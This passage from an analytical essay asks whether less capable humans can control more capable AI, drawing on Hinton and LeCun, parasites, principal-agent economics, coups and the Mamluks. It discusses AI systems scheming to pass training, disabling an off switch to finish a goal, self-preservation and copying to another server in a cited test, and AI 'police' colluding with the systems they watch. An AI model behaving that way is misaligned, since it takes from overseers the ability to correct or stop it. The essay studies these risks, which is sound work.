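Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to the 2025 speech on LinkedIn, calling Hinton's idea "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years" (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*). LeCun proposes "objective-driven AI", systems hardwired to act only to complete objectives that people give them, within guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules such as "Don't run people over". LeCun regards these as the machine equivalent of instincts.

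The two proposals differ more than "simplified version" suggests. LeCun wants people to keep setting the objectives, which is control, whereas Hinton thinks subservience will fail and wants care to replace it. LeCun's plan also needs someone to specify empathy in a form a machine can use. His earlier design paper suggested a hard-wired drive that rewards a system for perceiving joy in nearby humans. A critique titled *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes that passage and argues that the plan leaves the hard part unsolved. A system rewarded for perceiving joy might just make people smile, whether or not they are happy.

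Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of World Labs, rejected the framing. She told CNN that AI should preserve "human dignity and human agency", and that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to. At the 2026 conference, she called for "science, not science fiction" and said that AI is "a rapidly evolving tool" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

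Li is right that the metaphor implies little agency for people, because a baby has very little. Hinton would answer that people may not be able to keep their agency just by asking for it. If machines can outthink people, people need some way of keeping their agency, and Li's remarks describe that goal more than a method for reaching it. Her position is strongest if AI remains a tool, but that is harder to defend for systems that choose their own steps and have left their test environments.

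### Could engineers copy evolution?

An obvious objection is that evolution took a very long time to do this. *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay on what engineers might borrow from nature, points out that natural selection has been aligning animals' brains with their genes for 540 million years. The best reply is in Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues that learning is far faster than evolution. At two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection slightly shifts the mix of genes. Training an AI is more like learning than like evolution, so it need not take millions of years.

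The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) argues that in biological brains a small set of simple drives keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. A lack of shared genes does not rule out parental care, since LeCun observes that parental drives extend to helpless animals of other species, including some that people would otherwise eat. The deer at the loudspeaker are another example. But this care is inconsistent. People can feel protective of lambs and still eat them, so a superintelligence that felt the same way about humans would not be very reassuring.

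The bigger difficulty is knowing what to select for. Babies whose mothers ignored them tended to die, so evolution favored mothers who responded to their babies. Engineers can observe how a system treats people, but it might treat them well for some reason other than caring about them, and stop when that reason disappears.

In November 2025 Hinton said that work on his proposal had "not really" begun. A year later, Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried it in a very small simulated world, with the machine as the child. The child network can earn reward from its own task or bring water to a thirsty person, but the water is sometimes poisoned. A mother network evaluates the child's choices only during training. The child learns to score each action by its consequences for the other person, and a veto blocks any action that scores below one half if a better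 one is available.

Balogh proves that if a learner's objective and inputs leave out what happens to the other person, it will learn the same behaviour however one labels the harms, so care has to come from outside its objective. Scaling down the value of harmful actions also fails, because a large enough reward can still make them the best choice. The veto resembles one of LeCun's guardrails more than a mother's love. With it in place, no avoidable harm occurred in 486 test episodes, but the test world contained only 27 types of situation. Balogh also did not test a child more capable than its mother, or establish that the child would choose to keep the veto.

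### Whose instinct?

Boran calls the metaphor sexist, though not necessarily intentionally, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, adds that the science of maternal instinct is disputed. Many women feel no immediate bond with their newborn, and attachment often develops over time.

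Both criticisms are fair, but changing the proposal's name would answer them. Adults without children also react to a baby's cry within a fifth of a second. The psychologist Alison Gopnik recommends caregivers in general, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers, as a model for AI. Harrison Dupré's point about bonding slightly helps Hinton's case, since a disposition that people partly learn is more promising to train into a machine than one that depends on pregnancy. Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that computers lack the chemistry and physiology behind human care. This does not defeat the proposal, because safety depends on conduct rather than feelings. But Boran adds that simulated care may not last when incentives change, which is the difficulty Balogh's veto was meant to address.

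### When parents overrule children

Parents constantly overrule their children for the children's own good, and a machine with parental feelings might do the same to adults. It might also do too much for them. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the possibility that powerful AI would spoil people so much that they become passive.

The best answer is that good parents try to make themselves unnecessary. They let a child take risks and make more of its own decisions each year. People also care for adults without treating them as infants. A daughter may help her elderly father stay in his own house, for example, even though she would prefer him to move. Such care would meet much of Li's concern about dignity. But children gain independence partly because they grow up, and humans would not grow up to match a superintelligence. The elderly father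 can also call a lawyer if his daughter stops respecting his wishes. Without a similar way to enforce their wishes, people would have only as much freedom as the superintelligence judged good for them.

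## Parasites, cats and genes

A baby has a mind much like its mother's, but other counterexamples to the claim from precedent involve things with very little mind, or none, that change what people and animals do. In a January 2025 letter to the Guardian, Rachel Withers gave coronaviruses as an example of the "pretty dumb" things that regulate human behaviour (Withers and Burt, 2025). Hinton had already considered that example in a May 2023 interview with the Spectator, where he said of Covid that "it's just screwing with us. It's not in charge" (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*).

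Hinton's distinction is sound. Governments chose to close schools and ground aircraft to protect lives that people already valued. The virus had no goals for anyone to serve. People could not end the pandemic at will, but that doesn't mean the virus controlled them, just as an earthquake doesn't govern a city because people can't stop it. If everything that changes behaviour counts as a controller, then the weather controls us all, and the claim from precedent is false for a reason that has no bearing on AI. Covid still shows that something without any intelligence can do enormous harm.

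A parasite that changes behaviour from inside the brain is a harder case.

### Rats that lose their fear of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in the intestines of cats, wild or domestic. Cats shed its egg-like cysts in their faeces, and a rat that swallows them becomes infected. The parasite then forms cysts in the rat's brain that can last for the rest of the rat's life. If a cat eats the rat, the cycle starts again.

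A parasite that made rats bolder around cats would therefore tend to leave more offspring. *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association* (Vyas, 2015) describes the "behavioral manipulation hypothesis", which predicts that parasites can change a host's behaviour in ways that benefit the parasite and not the host. This kind of manipulation requires no intention, only genes that affect another animal's behaviour.

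The best-known test is by Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*. Joanne Webster later described the method in *Who makes the decisions?* (2025). Each rat spent its nights in an outdoor pen two metres square, with a different smell in each corner: its own bedding, plain water, rabbit urine and cat urine. The researchers moved the smells around between tests and scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats had the parasite. Uninfected rats strongly avoided the cat corner, while infected rats were attracted to it overall.

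The team used cat urine to signal danger because letting in live cats would have been unethical. The claim that infected rats are more likely to be eaten is therefore still an inference.

Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific*, repeated the test indoors with ten infected and ten uninfected rats. They put bobcat urine in one quarter of a round arena and rabbit urine in the opposite quarter. Of the time they spent in those two quarters, uninfected rats spent about 35% on the bobcat side and infected rats spent 61%. A rat with no preference would spend 50% there. The team also tested other kinds of fear and found them intact.

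Thirteen years later, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (2020). Their infected mice became bolder about almost everything. In the table, the rat results come from the 2007 study and the mouse results from the 2020 one.

| Animals | Test | Effect of infection |
|---|---|---|
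| Rats | Bobcat urine against rabbit urine | Avoidance of the bobcat side became a mild attraction |
| Rats | A towel and collar that a cat had used | None; infected rats also stayed well away |
| Rats | A tone they had learned to associate with electric shocks | None; they froze as often as the others |
| Rats | An open arena, as a test of anxiety | None |
| Mice | A raised maze with exposed arms, as a test of anxiety | They spent more time on the exposed arms |
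| Mice | A choice of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and their own smell | They spent more time near the fox and guinea pig smells, with no special attraction to bobcat |
| Mice | An anaesthetised rat, which is a predator of mice | They avoided it less |
| Mice | An experimenter's hand | They went up to it and touched it |

Boillat and colleagues also found that mice with more cysts in their brains tended to behave more boldly, and they attribute the changes to inflammation. They call the idea that infection specifically removes the fear of cats a "myth", at least in mice. Webster prefers to study rats because infected mice, unlike infected rats, become visibly ill, and lists experiments in which infected rats reacted normally to the smell of dogs, foxes and mink. The two species may respond differently to the parasite, or the infection may just have been more severe in the mice.

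Who is right matters little to the question of control. If the parasite inflames the brain and leaves the animal reckless, it steers the animal no more than a fever does. If it removes only the fear of cats, its influence is remarkably precise, but the rat still pursues its own goals in everything else. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald found in *Parasite-altered behaviour* that infection made no difference to social status or mating success in a colony of 36 rats. The rats went on competing for food, rank and mates, and the infected ones differed only in being more inclined to explore new things.

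The parasite does not seem to control the mouse's behavior from moment to moment, either. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that mice remained unafraid of cat urine even after their bodies had cleared most of the parasite, which suggests a lasting change to the brain.

Researchers disagree about what the alteration is. In *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*, House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) found that the smell of cats activated parts of infected rats' brains that normally deal with sexual arousal. Webster's group suspects dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. In one of its experiments, infected cells released 350% more dopamine than uninfected ones, but when another group deleted one of the parasite genes thought to be responsible, it found no difference.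 People can prevent the change, although neither the rat nor the parasite could have ended it. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine, prevented it in rats that ate the drug in fruit jelly, and worked at least as well as standard drugs against the parasite.

### The evidence in people

About 30% of people carry the parasite, so if it controlled its hosts, this would be a serious matter for humans too, but the evidence is much weaker in humans than in rodents. In *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* (2011), Flegr, Lenochova and colleagues asked people to rate the smell of cat urine. Infected men found it more attractive than uninfected men did, but infected women found it less attractive than uninfected women did. If the parasite drew people towards cats, it should not have opposite effects in men and women.

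Studies have also linked infection to several mental illnesses. Webster considers the link with schizophrenia well supported and some of the others questionable. But these correlations do not show that the parasite causes illness, since being ill, or the circumstances that come with it, could also affect who becomes infected.

Even where the parasite affects people, Webster expects most effects to be by-products of what evolved in rodents. Californian sea otters with brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma* are 3.7 times as likely to be attacked by sharks. This doesn't benefit the parasite, because it cannot reproduce sexually in a shark.

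Webster nevertheless thinks the parasite raises questions about free will and how much a host controls its own behaviour. Those are fair questions, but hormones, hunger and lack of sleep raise them too. A person whose mood or judgement has shifted a little still decides where to live and whether to keep a cat.

### The cat's purr

Cats also influence people directly, and they have some idea of what they want. In *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), McComb, Taylor and colleagues recorded ten cats purring, both when they were seeking food and when they were not. They played the recordings at equal volume to 50 people. Listeners, including those who had never owned a cat, found the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. These purrs contain a higher-pitched sound at around 380 hertz, which National Geographic's *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr* compares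 to the pitch of a crying baby. When the researchers removed only that sound, people found the purrs less urgent.

Humans probably respond to the cry in a cat's purr because of an old sensitivity to the cries of the young. Cats may partly learn to make the cry. According to National Geographic, they seem to discover that exaggerating it works, and those that live one-to-one with an owner do it most. In *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), the biologist Jerry Coyne suggests raising kittens by hand, away from their mothers, to find out how much is learned.

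Purring gives a cat limited power over its owner. McComb said in Scientific American's *Manipulative meow* that purring is probably more acceptable than open meowing, which is likely to get a cat thrown out of the bedroom. A cat can get its breakfast half an hour earlier by purring, but the owner still buys the food, decides whether the cat will have kittens and can give it away.

### Why these are poor models for control

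The parasite and the cat each rely on one narrow effect, which depends on a response that evolved in the host long ago, and neither can use that effect differently when circumstances change. Webster studied a colony of rats that had lived for about three years in an enclosure that cats could not reach. About 35% carried the parasite, the same proportion as in the wild, probably because mothers passed it to their young. If those rats had lost their fear of cats, the parasite would not have benefited, but it had no way to make them do something more useful.

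Viruses are a partial exception. Hinton uses the Omicron variant to show how fast they evolve, and a new variant can spread among people whose vaccines worked well against an older one. But this occurs because some copies happen to spread better than others. The virus still cannot direct people toward a goal, and it can adapt to a vaccine only after the vaccine has begun to work.

To control a more capable AI, people would need to give it new tasks, notice when it went wrong, and correct or stop it. Nothing in these cases does any of that. They show that a simple thing can reliably affect a complex one for a very long time, provided the complex one does not find a way around it. The same is true of genes, which affect much more than how an animal responds to the smell of cats.

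### Subservient to our drives

Yann LeCun uses human drives to argue that intelligence does not lead to dominance. In a social media post covered by The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he accepted that machines will surpass people in every domain but said that humans would still be the "apex species" that sets the agenda. He pointed to leaders with cleverer staff, and argued that people, though intelligent, remain subservient to drives that evolution built into them. The drive to dominate is one of these, he said, and some people lack it, so designers can leave it out of AI. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes him as saying that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

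The best support for this is the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, described in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, builds a picture of the world and makes plans. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and sends out the rewards that determine what the learning system learns to want. It is by far the less capable of the two and can barely learn.

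The steering system also can't interpret the learning system's thoughts. Suppose a young scientist makes a foolish mistake in front of someone she admires, and feels ashamed. Part of that feeling comes from the steering system, which has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learning system learn to predict the steering system's upcoming responses, such as goosebumps, tears or laughter. Laughter starts as a baby's response to mild danger in a safe setting, like tickling. As these circuits learn to associate new situations with that response, jokes come to trigger it too.

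Asterisk says the theory's details are far from proven. One piece of evidence for it is that the steering regions contain an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types, which suggests that much of the brain's evolved detail is there. If Byrnes is right, a fixed and simple system can keep supplying the motives of a much more capable one, including motives about things the simpler system cannot understand.

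This is encouraging for a less capable designer. If she chose the right drives and protected them from change, the machine would use its intelligence to serve them, because it would have no other reason to do anything. She would not have to follow its reasoning or win an argument with it. LeCun requires this protection in his design paper, writing that the module holding the built-in drives "must be immutable and not subject to learning" (quoted in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*).

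### Contraception

The philosopher Nicholas Agar points out a problem with this in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), a reply to Bostrom. He writes that natural selection "sought to control us by making sex pleasurable", but that people were clever enough to invent contraception, which let them keep the pleasure without reproducing. If humans can escape this control, a superintelligent AI should be able to escape human control.

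"Sought" is a figure of speech, since natural selection has no goals. Genes that made sex enjoyable became common because sex led to children. The example still holds, because people who use contraception are following the drive that evolution gave them. LeCun is right that they remain subservient to it, but the drive no longer does what it evolved to do.

A machine that cannot change a drive may therefore still satisfy it in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. One with a hardwired drive to obey orders might learn to steer people towards giving orders that are easy to obey. It would obey every order, but people would gradually stop setting the goals. More intelligence makes this worse, because a more capable agent will find more ways to satisfy the drive without serving its purpose.

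Contraception has not stopped people's genes from spreading, though. There are more than eight billion people, and many of them want children for their own sake and use contraception to choose when to have them. If that wish is partly inherited, it should become more common, because people who have it will tend to leave more descendants. So a crude set of drives has worked tolerably well even in a species clever enough to get round them. That may not be good enough for someone designing a machine, however. Genes can spread well even when many people have no children, but if a machine prevents people from switching it off even once, they may not get another chance to stop it.

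Natural selection also had only partial control over people, because it shaped what they want but cannot detect or correct their use of contraception. Human designers can shape what a machine wants and also notice and correct its mistakes, and Agar's case for optimism rests on this. He expects machines to become capable agents gradually. The early ones will be clumsy, so people will notice their bad motives and rewrite their code, which parents cannot do with a teenager. His examples include a cleaning robot that rams people and a cancer-research system that forms the goal of causing cancer and starts recommending tobacco and sunbeds. He grants that people could do little about a superintelligence that already wanted them dead, but thinks these earlier corrections make such a machine unlikely.

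Agar's examples are all faults that would show in a clumsy machine's behaviour. The contraception problem is different because the fault stayed hidden until people were capable enough to exploit it. For most of human history, wanting sex and wanting children led to much the same behaviour. An overseer checking early humans for bad motives, with full power to correct them, would have seen them having plenty of children and found nothing to fix. A designer who corrects a machine while it is weak could miss a fault in the same way, and would then need to be able to correct the machine again once it is strong.

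## Leaders and their more capable staff

Human leaders often direct, overrule and dismiss people cleverer than themselves. A baby or a parasite can't do any of these things, so leaders are a much stronger counterexample to the claim from precedent. Their example is also one of LeCun's main reasons for thinking people can stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves.

### LeCun's case for the "apex species"

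In *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, Harrison Dupré quotes a post in which LeCun wrote that most people have "no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", and asked why smarter machines should feel more threatening. In his "apex species" post, LeCun argues that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate, since the cleverest humans are not usually the ones who dominate others or want to. He says the drive comes from having evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves therefore have it too, but orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not. He concludes that people can design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member" who does not want the boss's job, and go on setting the agenda themselves.

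As The Decoder reported, he also expects AI to have no reason to compete with people for resources, because people will set its goals.

LeCun has argued this for years. *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, compares intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but do not make it want to. In India in February 2026, he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will want to dominate only if people hardwire the desire into them. "Of course, we won't do that," he added, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). An October interview by Forlini (2026) is titled *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

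The animal evidence is more mixed than the post suggests. According to the 2019 article, female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that social life creates the wish to dominate, and the article suggests testosterone as the cause instead. A machine has no testosterone either, so LeCun's conclusion doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

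Leaders and their staff are a better counterexample. A finance minister may know far less economics than her chief economist, and may be less intelligent too. She still decides whether to aim for lower inflation or more jobs, and she can dismiss him against his wishes. Because this gives her control over him, the claim that a less capable party never controls a more capable one is false, unless it is limited to large gaps in capability.

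Even here, the gap in capability may be smaller than it looks, because the minister is probably better at winning elections and making deals. The economist's lack of ambition is also only part of what protects the minister. Some advisers do want the minister's job, and she can usually survive having one on her staff.

### Power as a means

The main objection to LeCun is that an agent can seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell raised the objection with LeCun and Zador in a Facebook argument about their article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces that argument.

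Russell described a simple mathematical problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable the person first. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time when it leaves the button alone and every time when it presses it. Because nothing else counts in its reward, the best plan includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

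LeCun replied that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and pointed out that nobody builds cars without brakes. In his view, they could add new terms to the robot's objective when it misbehaved, or build a second machine specifically to stop it. He also argued that goals adopted as a means to other goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, since orangutans would otherwise try to dominate one another.

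The orangutan is a weak example, because an animal that lives mostly alone has little use for power over others. The comparison with brakes is stronger. Russell replied that people already give powerful systems the wrong objective, and cited Facebook, which had tried to maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Both points are correct, but Facebook could make the change because its software did nothing to prevent it, whereas Russell is worried about a system that has a reason to resist the change.

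Zador doubted that killing people would be a robot's best plan, since people would fight back. He said a robot powerful enough that people posed no threat could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he wanted to avoid that too. People would still be alive, but they would have lost control because they couldn't switch the robot off.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Hinton repeated his prediction that capable agents will make survival a subgoal, which rests on the same reasoning. The writer was sceptical because, in the test Hinton had cited as evidence, the instructions told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and the material spelled out how it might copy itself to another server. This is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot wanted to live in the way people do. It is a weaker objection to the instrumental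 argument, which predicts that a system will preserve itself even if it cares only about its assigned goal.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting a machine's values right, while Russell would not be. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody was discussing the right quantity, the probability that seeking power is the best strategy or that training will produce power-seeking. Russell's robot example shows that a machine can seek power without having that desire built in, but because the example was constructed to produce that result, it cannot show how often real systems will seek power.

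### What a principal loses

Economists have studied the relationship between leaders and cleverer staff for decades as the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and has different interests.

Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project that earns £100,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project has an 80% chance of success if the manager works hard and a 50% chance if she makes little effort. For her, the extra effort of working hard is as bad as losing £9,000. The owner can see whether the project succeeded, but not how hard the manager worked.

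If he could see her effort, he could pay her £9,000 for working hard. Since he can't, he has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises her chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £30,000 to be worth the effort (0.3 × £30,000 = £9,000). She will earn it 80% of the time, which costs him £24,000 on average.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Manager's average pay | Owner's average profit |
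|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can see her effort | 80% | £9,000 | £71,000 |
| The owner pays a £30,000 bonus for success | 80% | £24,000 | £56,000 |
| The owner pays no bonus and she coasts | 50% | £0 | £50,000 |

The bonus is his best option, but it leaves him £15,000 worse off than he would be if he could watch her. She gains the same amount, which economists call an agency rent.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this work to argue against Paul Christiano's fear that people will gradually lose control to AI agents. Hanson wrote that economists had not found that smarter agents cause bigger problems, other things being equal. Their models usually assume an agent who reasons perfectly, yet the principal's losses tend to be modest. The manager in the example already works out what is best for her, so replacing her with a genius who had the same options would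 not increase the owner's losses.

But the manager has only two options, to work or to coast, and the owner knows both. The owner's worst outcome is £50,000. If the manager could also empty the company's bank account in a way he had never thought of, the table would not show how much he could lose.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), looked for economic research on cases in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. After a long search, which included asking several specialists, they found only two papers. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. In the vast majority of models, the principal also knows every action the agent could take, so these models can't test the fear that an AI will do something nobody foresaw.

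In a few models, the principal is unaware of something. In one, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-term results by making later ones worse. The worker does this, and the employer is worse off. Carlier and Davidson point out that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The uncertain part is how much a real principal would overlook, and we can't learn that from the model.

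They also found that the models' results are very sensitive to the assumptions, and that rents measure only part of the danger. An agent might use her wages to buy a gun and shoot the principal, and economists would not count that harm as a rent. Christiano's worry is partly about harm beyond the rents themselves. He told them that he expects AI agents to earn ordinary rents, and that the main loss comes later, when the rents have given the agents more influence over the future than people have.

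So the economic research is poor evidence for either side, though it may still supply useful tools. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that when an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals, it exploits the hidden information that economists have long studied. But economists' usual remedy is a contract, and most of their models assume that a court will enforce it. Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson on these grounds in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Agents betray their principals "when they can get away with it", he wrote, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that can stop them.

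### A young king and a young heir

Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable servants, and suspects the child does better.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, tells a similar story with a worse outlook. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no trusted adult to advise him, and cannot read a CV or check a reference, so he must rely on interviews and work trials that he designs himself. Three kinds of people apply:

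- Saints, who want to help him.
- Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases him, even if it harms him in the long run.
- Schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes and will behave perfectly until they have it.

All three kinds of candidate can pass the child's work trials. If he hires a Schemer, he may be penniless by the time he is old enough to understand what happened. The child stands for people training an AI more capable than themselves, and the work trials stand for the training. Because developers reward behaviour that looks good to them, they could end up with any of the three.

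Greater ability makes a Saint more useful, but it also makes a Schemer harder to detect. Hanson's young king can benefit from more capable ministers because a court usually has other adults who can judge a minister's work and punish treason. Cotra's heir has nobody to do this, which mostly explains why the two stories end differently.

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky suggests ways the child in Cotra's essay could protect himself. He could limit what the new manager is allowed to know or decide. He could also have the candidates criticise one another, so that he only had to check simple facts. Developers have a further advantage over the child, because they form their candidates from the start and can test them at every stage. Rulers have tried something similar with soldiers.

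### Slaves and soldiers

LeCun's staff members obey willingly. In the Guardian letters from Withers and Burt, George Burt suggested slavery and political oppression as counterexamples, and said that differences in intelligence had no bearing on whether they succeeded. Slavery was certainly control, since slaveholders decided what enslaved people did and used violence to stop them leaving. Slaveholders had no greater natural ability than the people they enslaved, but they had weapons, courts and governments on their side, and several American states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read.

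Many enslaved people must have been more capable than the people who claimed to own them, so Burt is right that organised force can hold more capable people for generations. But this precedent gives little comfort about AI. Slaveholders had to keep using force against people who wanted to be free, and in Haiti the enslaved population defeated them and founded its own state in 1804. Controlling AI in the same way would depend on people always having more force than the machines.

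An army is harder for a ruler to control because the soldiers have the weapons. In April 1951, US President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and had publicly opposed Truman's policy of limiting the war. MacArthur knew far more about war than Truman, a former artillery captain, and most of the American public sided with the general, but he still went home. The other military chiefs backed the president, and the troops obeyed MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway. An army could overpower a president, but only if a great many soldiers agreed to do it, and MacArthur could not expect them to follow him.

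Other armies have tried to remove their leaders. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts it lists in 94 countries, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts and Europe had 12. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026 and uses broader categories, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

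*Coups and regimes* records 491 coup attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, a rate of about 4% a year. About half succeeded, so the average country had a 2% chance of a successful coup in any year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one successful coup in 50 years would be 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Few countries face the average risk, since coups cluster in some places and are almost unknown in others. Still, control that rarely fails in any one year can be quite likely to fail eventually. A country can recover civilian rule after a coup, but people might not be able to recover control from AI.

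Coup counts also miss some losses of control. Powell and Thyne exclude legal pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice in 2008 that the prime minister resign. They also exclude the Argentine military's removal of the president's cabinet in 1959, because the president stayed in office. A government that gives its generals whatever they ask for may never have a coup, even though it has ceded a good deal of control.

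In a footnote, Carlier and Davidson suggest that cases of kings killed by their own protectors may resemble AI risk more closely than the usual economic models do. Egypt's Mamluks, who were slave soldiers, are a clear example. Rulers bought them as boys or young men, mostly from the Turkic peoples of the steppe north of the Black Sea, then converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and freed them. They were far from home and had no local families, so they were supposed to be loyal only to the master who had raised them. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of them for this reason.

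Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a crusade under Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His Mamluks helped to defeat it the following year. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then began to give his own followers the positions that his father's Mamluks expected, and the Mamluks killed him in May 1250. They put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne, but one of their officers, Aybak, replaced her within about three months. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

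The Mamluks were better than the sultan's family at fighting, but not necessarily at anything else. The sultan set their goals and could dismiss them, but only as long as they obeyed him. Their case resembles AI more than MacArthur's does, because the sultan chose them young and controlled their training. The training seems to have worked, since they served al-Salih until he died. But it had made them loyal to him and to one another, and that loyalty did not extend to his son. A developer could make the same mistake with a machine that behaves well towards the people who trained it, and discover only when new managers take over that it isn't loyal to them.

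### Which protections would hold for AI?

Truman had several protections that Turanshah lacked. The gap in ability between him and his general was small, rival officers could check one another, the law was on his side, and he had a replacement ready.

The small gap in ability between leader and staff would be the first condition to fail with AI. A president who cannot plan a military campaign can still follow an explanation of one and ask a second general whether it makes sense. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI will advance gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*). A gradual advance would help people correct faults early, as Agar hopes, but the gap would still grow because the machines would improve much faster than the people supervising them.

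Rivalry between AI systems might be a more lasting safeguard. In the 2019 debate, LeCun proposed AI "police" with authority only over other AI systems, and Karnofsky's competing job candidates are a version of the same idea. People could then benefit from a contest between machines that they could not win themselves. But the police might have faults of their own, and they might side with the systems they were meant to restrain. Niger's presidential guard overthrew the elected president in July 2023. Powell and Thyne record another coup attempt on 29 August 2026, against the military government that had replaced him, and defence analysts at Janes note that the guard stayed loyal that time. Hanson says agents are harder to manage when they can coordinate easily, and copies of a single AI model might coordinate very easily.

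Law restrains generals partly because they fear prison and care what others think of them, and a machine may do neither. LeCun argues that people will have something better, since they can rewrite a machine's objective, whereas a government can only reward or punish a general. This is a real advantage that no president has had, but it lasts only as long as the machine lets people make the change, which is why researchers try to build machines that accept correction. Courts could also punish an AI's owners, but somebody has to carry out the courts' orders. Carlier and Davidson find it plausible that people could enforce contracts with AIs about as smart as humans, or could use other powerful AIs to enforce them, but not if the AIs are too powerful for human institutions to punish. They also expect people to stop using any AI that they cannot hold to a contract, though that depends on people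 still being able to stop.

Replacing an AI looks easier than replacing a general, because a company can switch to another model in an afternoon, and competition between models should keep their rents low. But people may become unable to do without AI systems altogether. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes how this could happen without a rebellion. If AI systems make better decisions than people, people will hand over most decisions, one at a time and for good reasons, until they no longer control the future. An owner could still dismiss any one system, but only by giving its work to another AI. If both came from the same training process, whatever made the first untrustworthy would probably be in its replacement too.

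## Guide dogs

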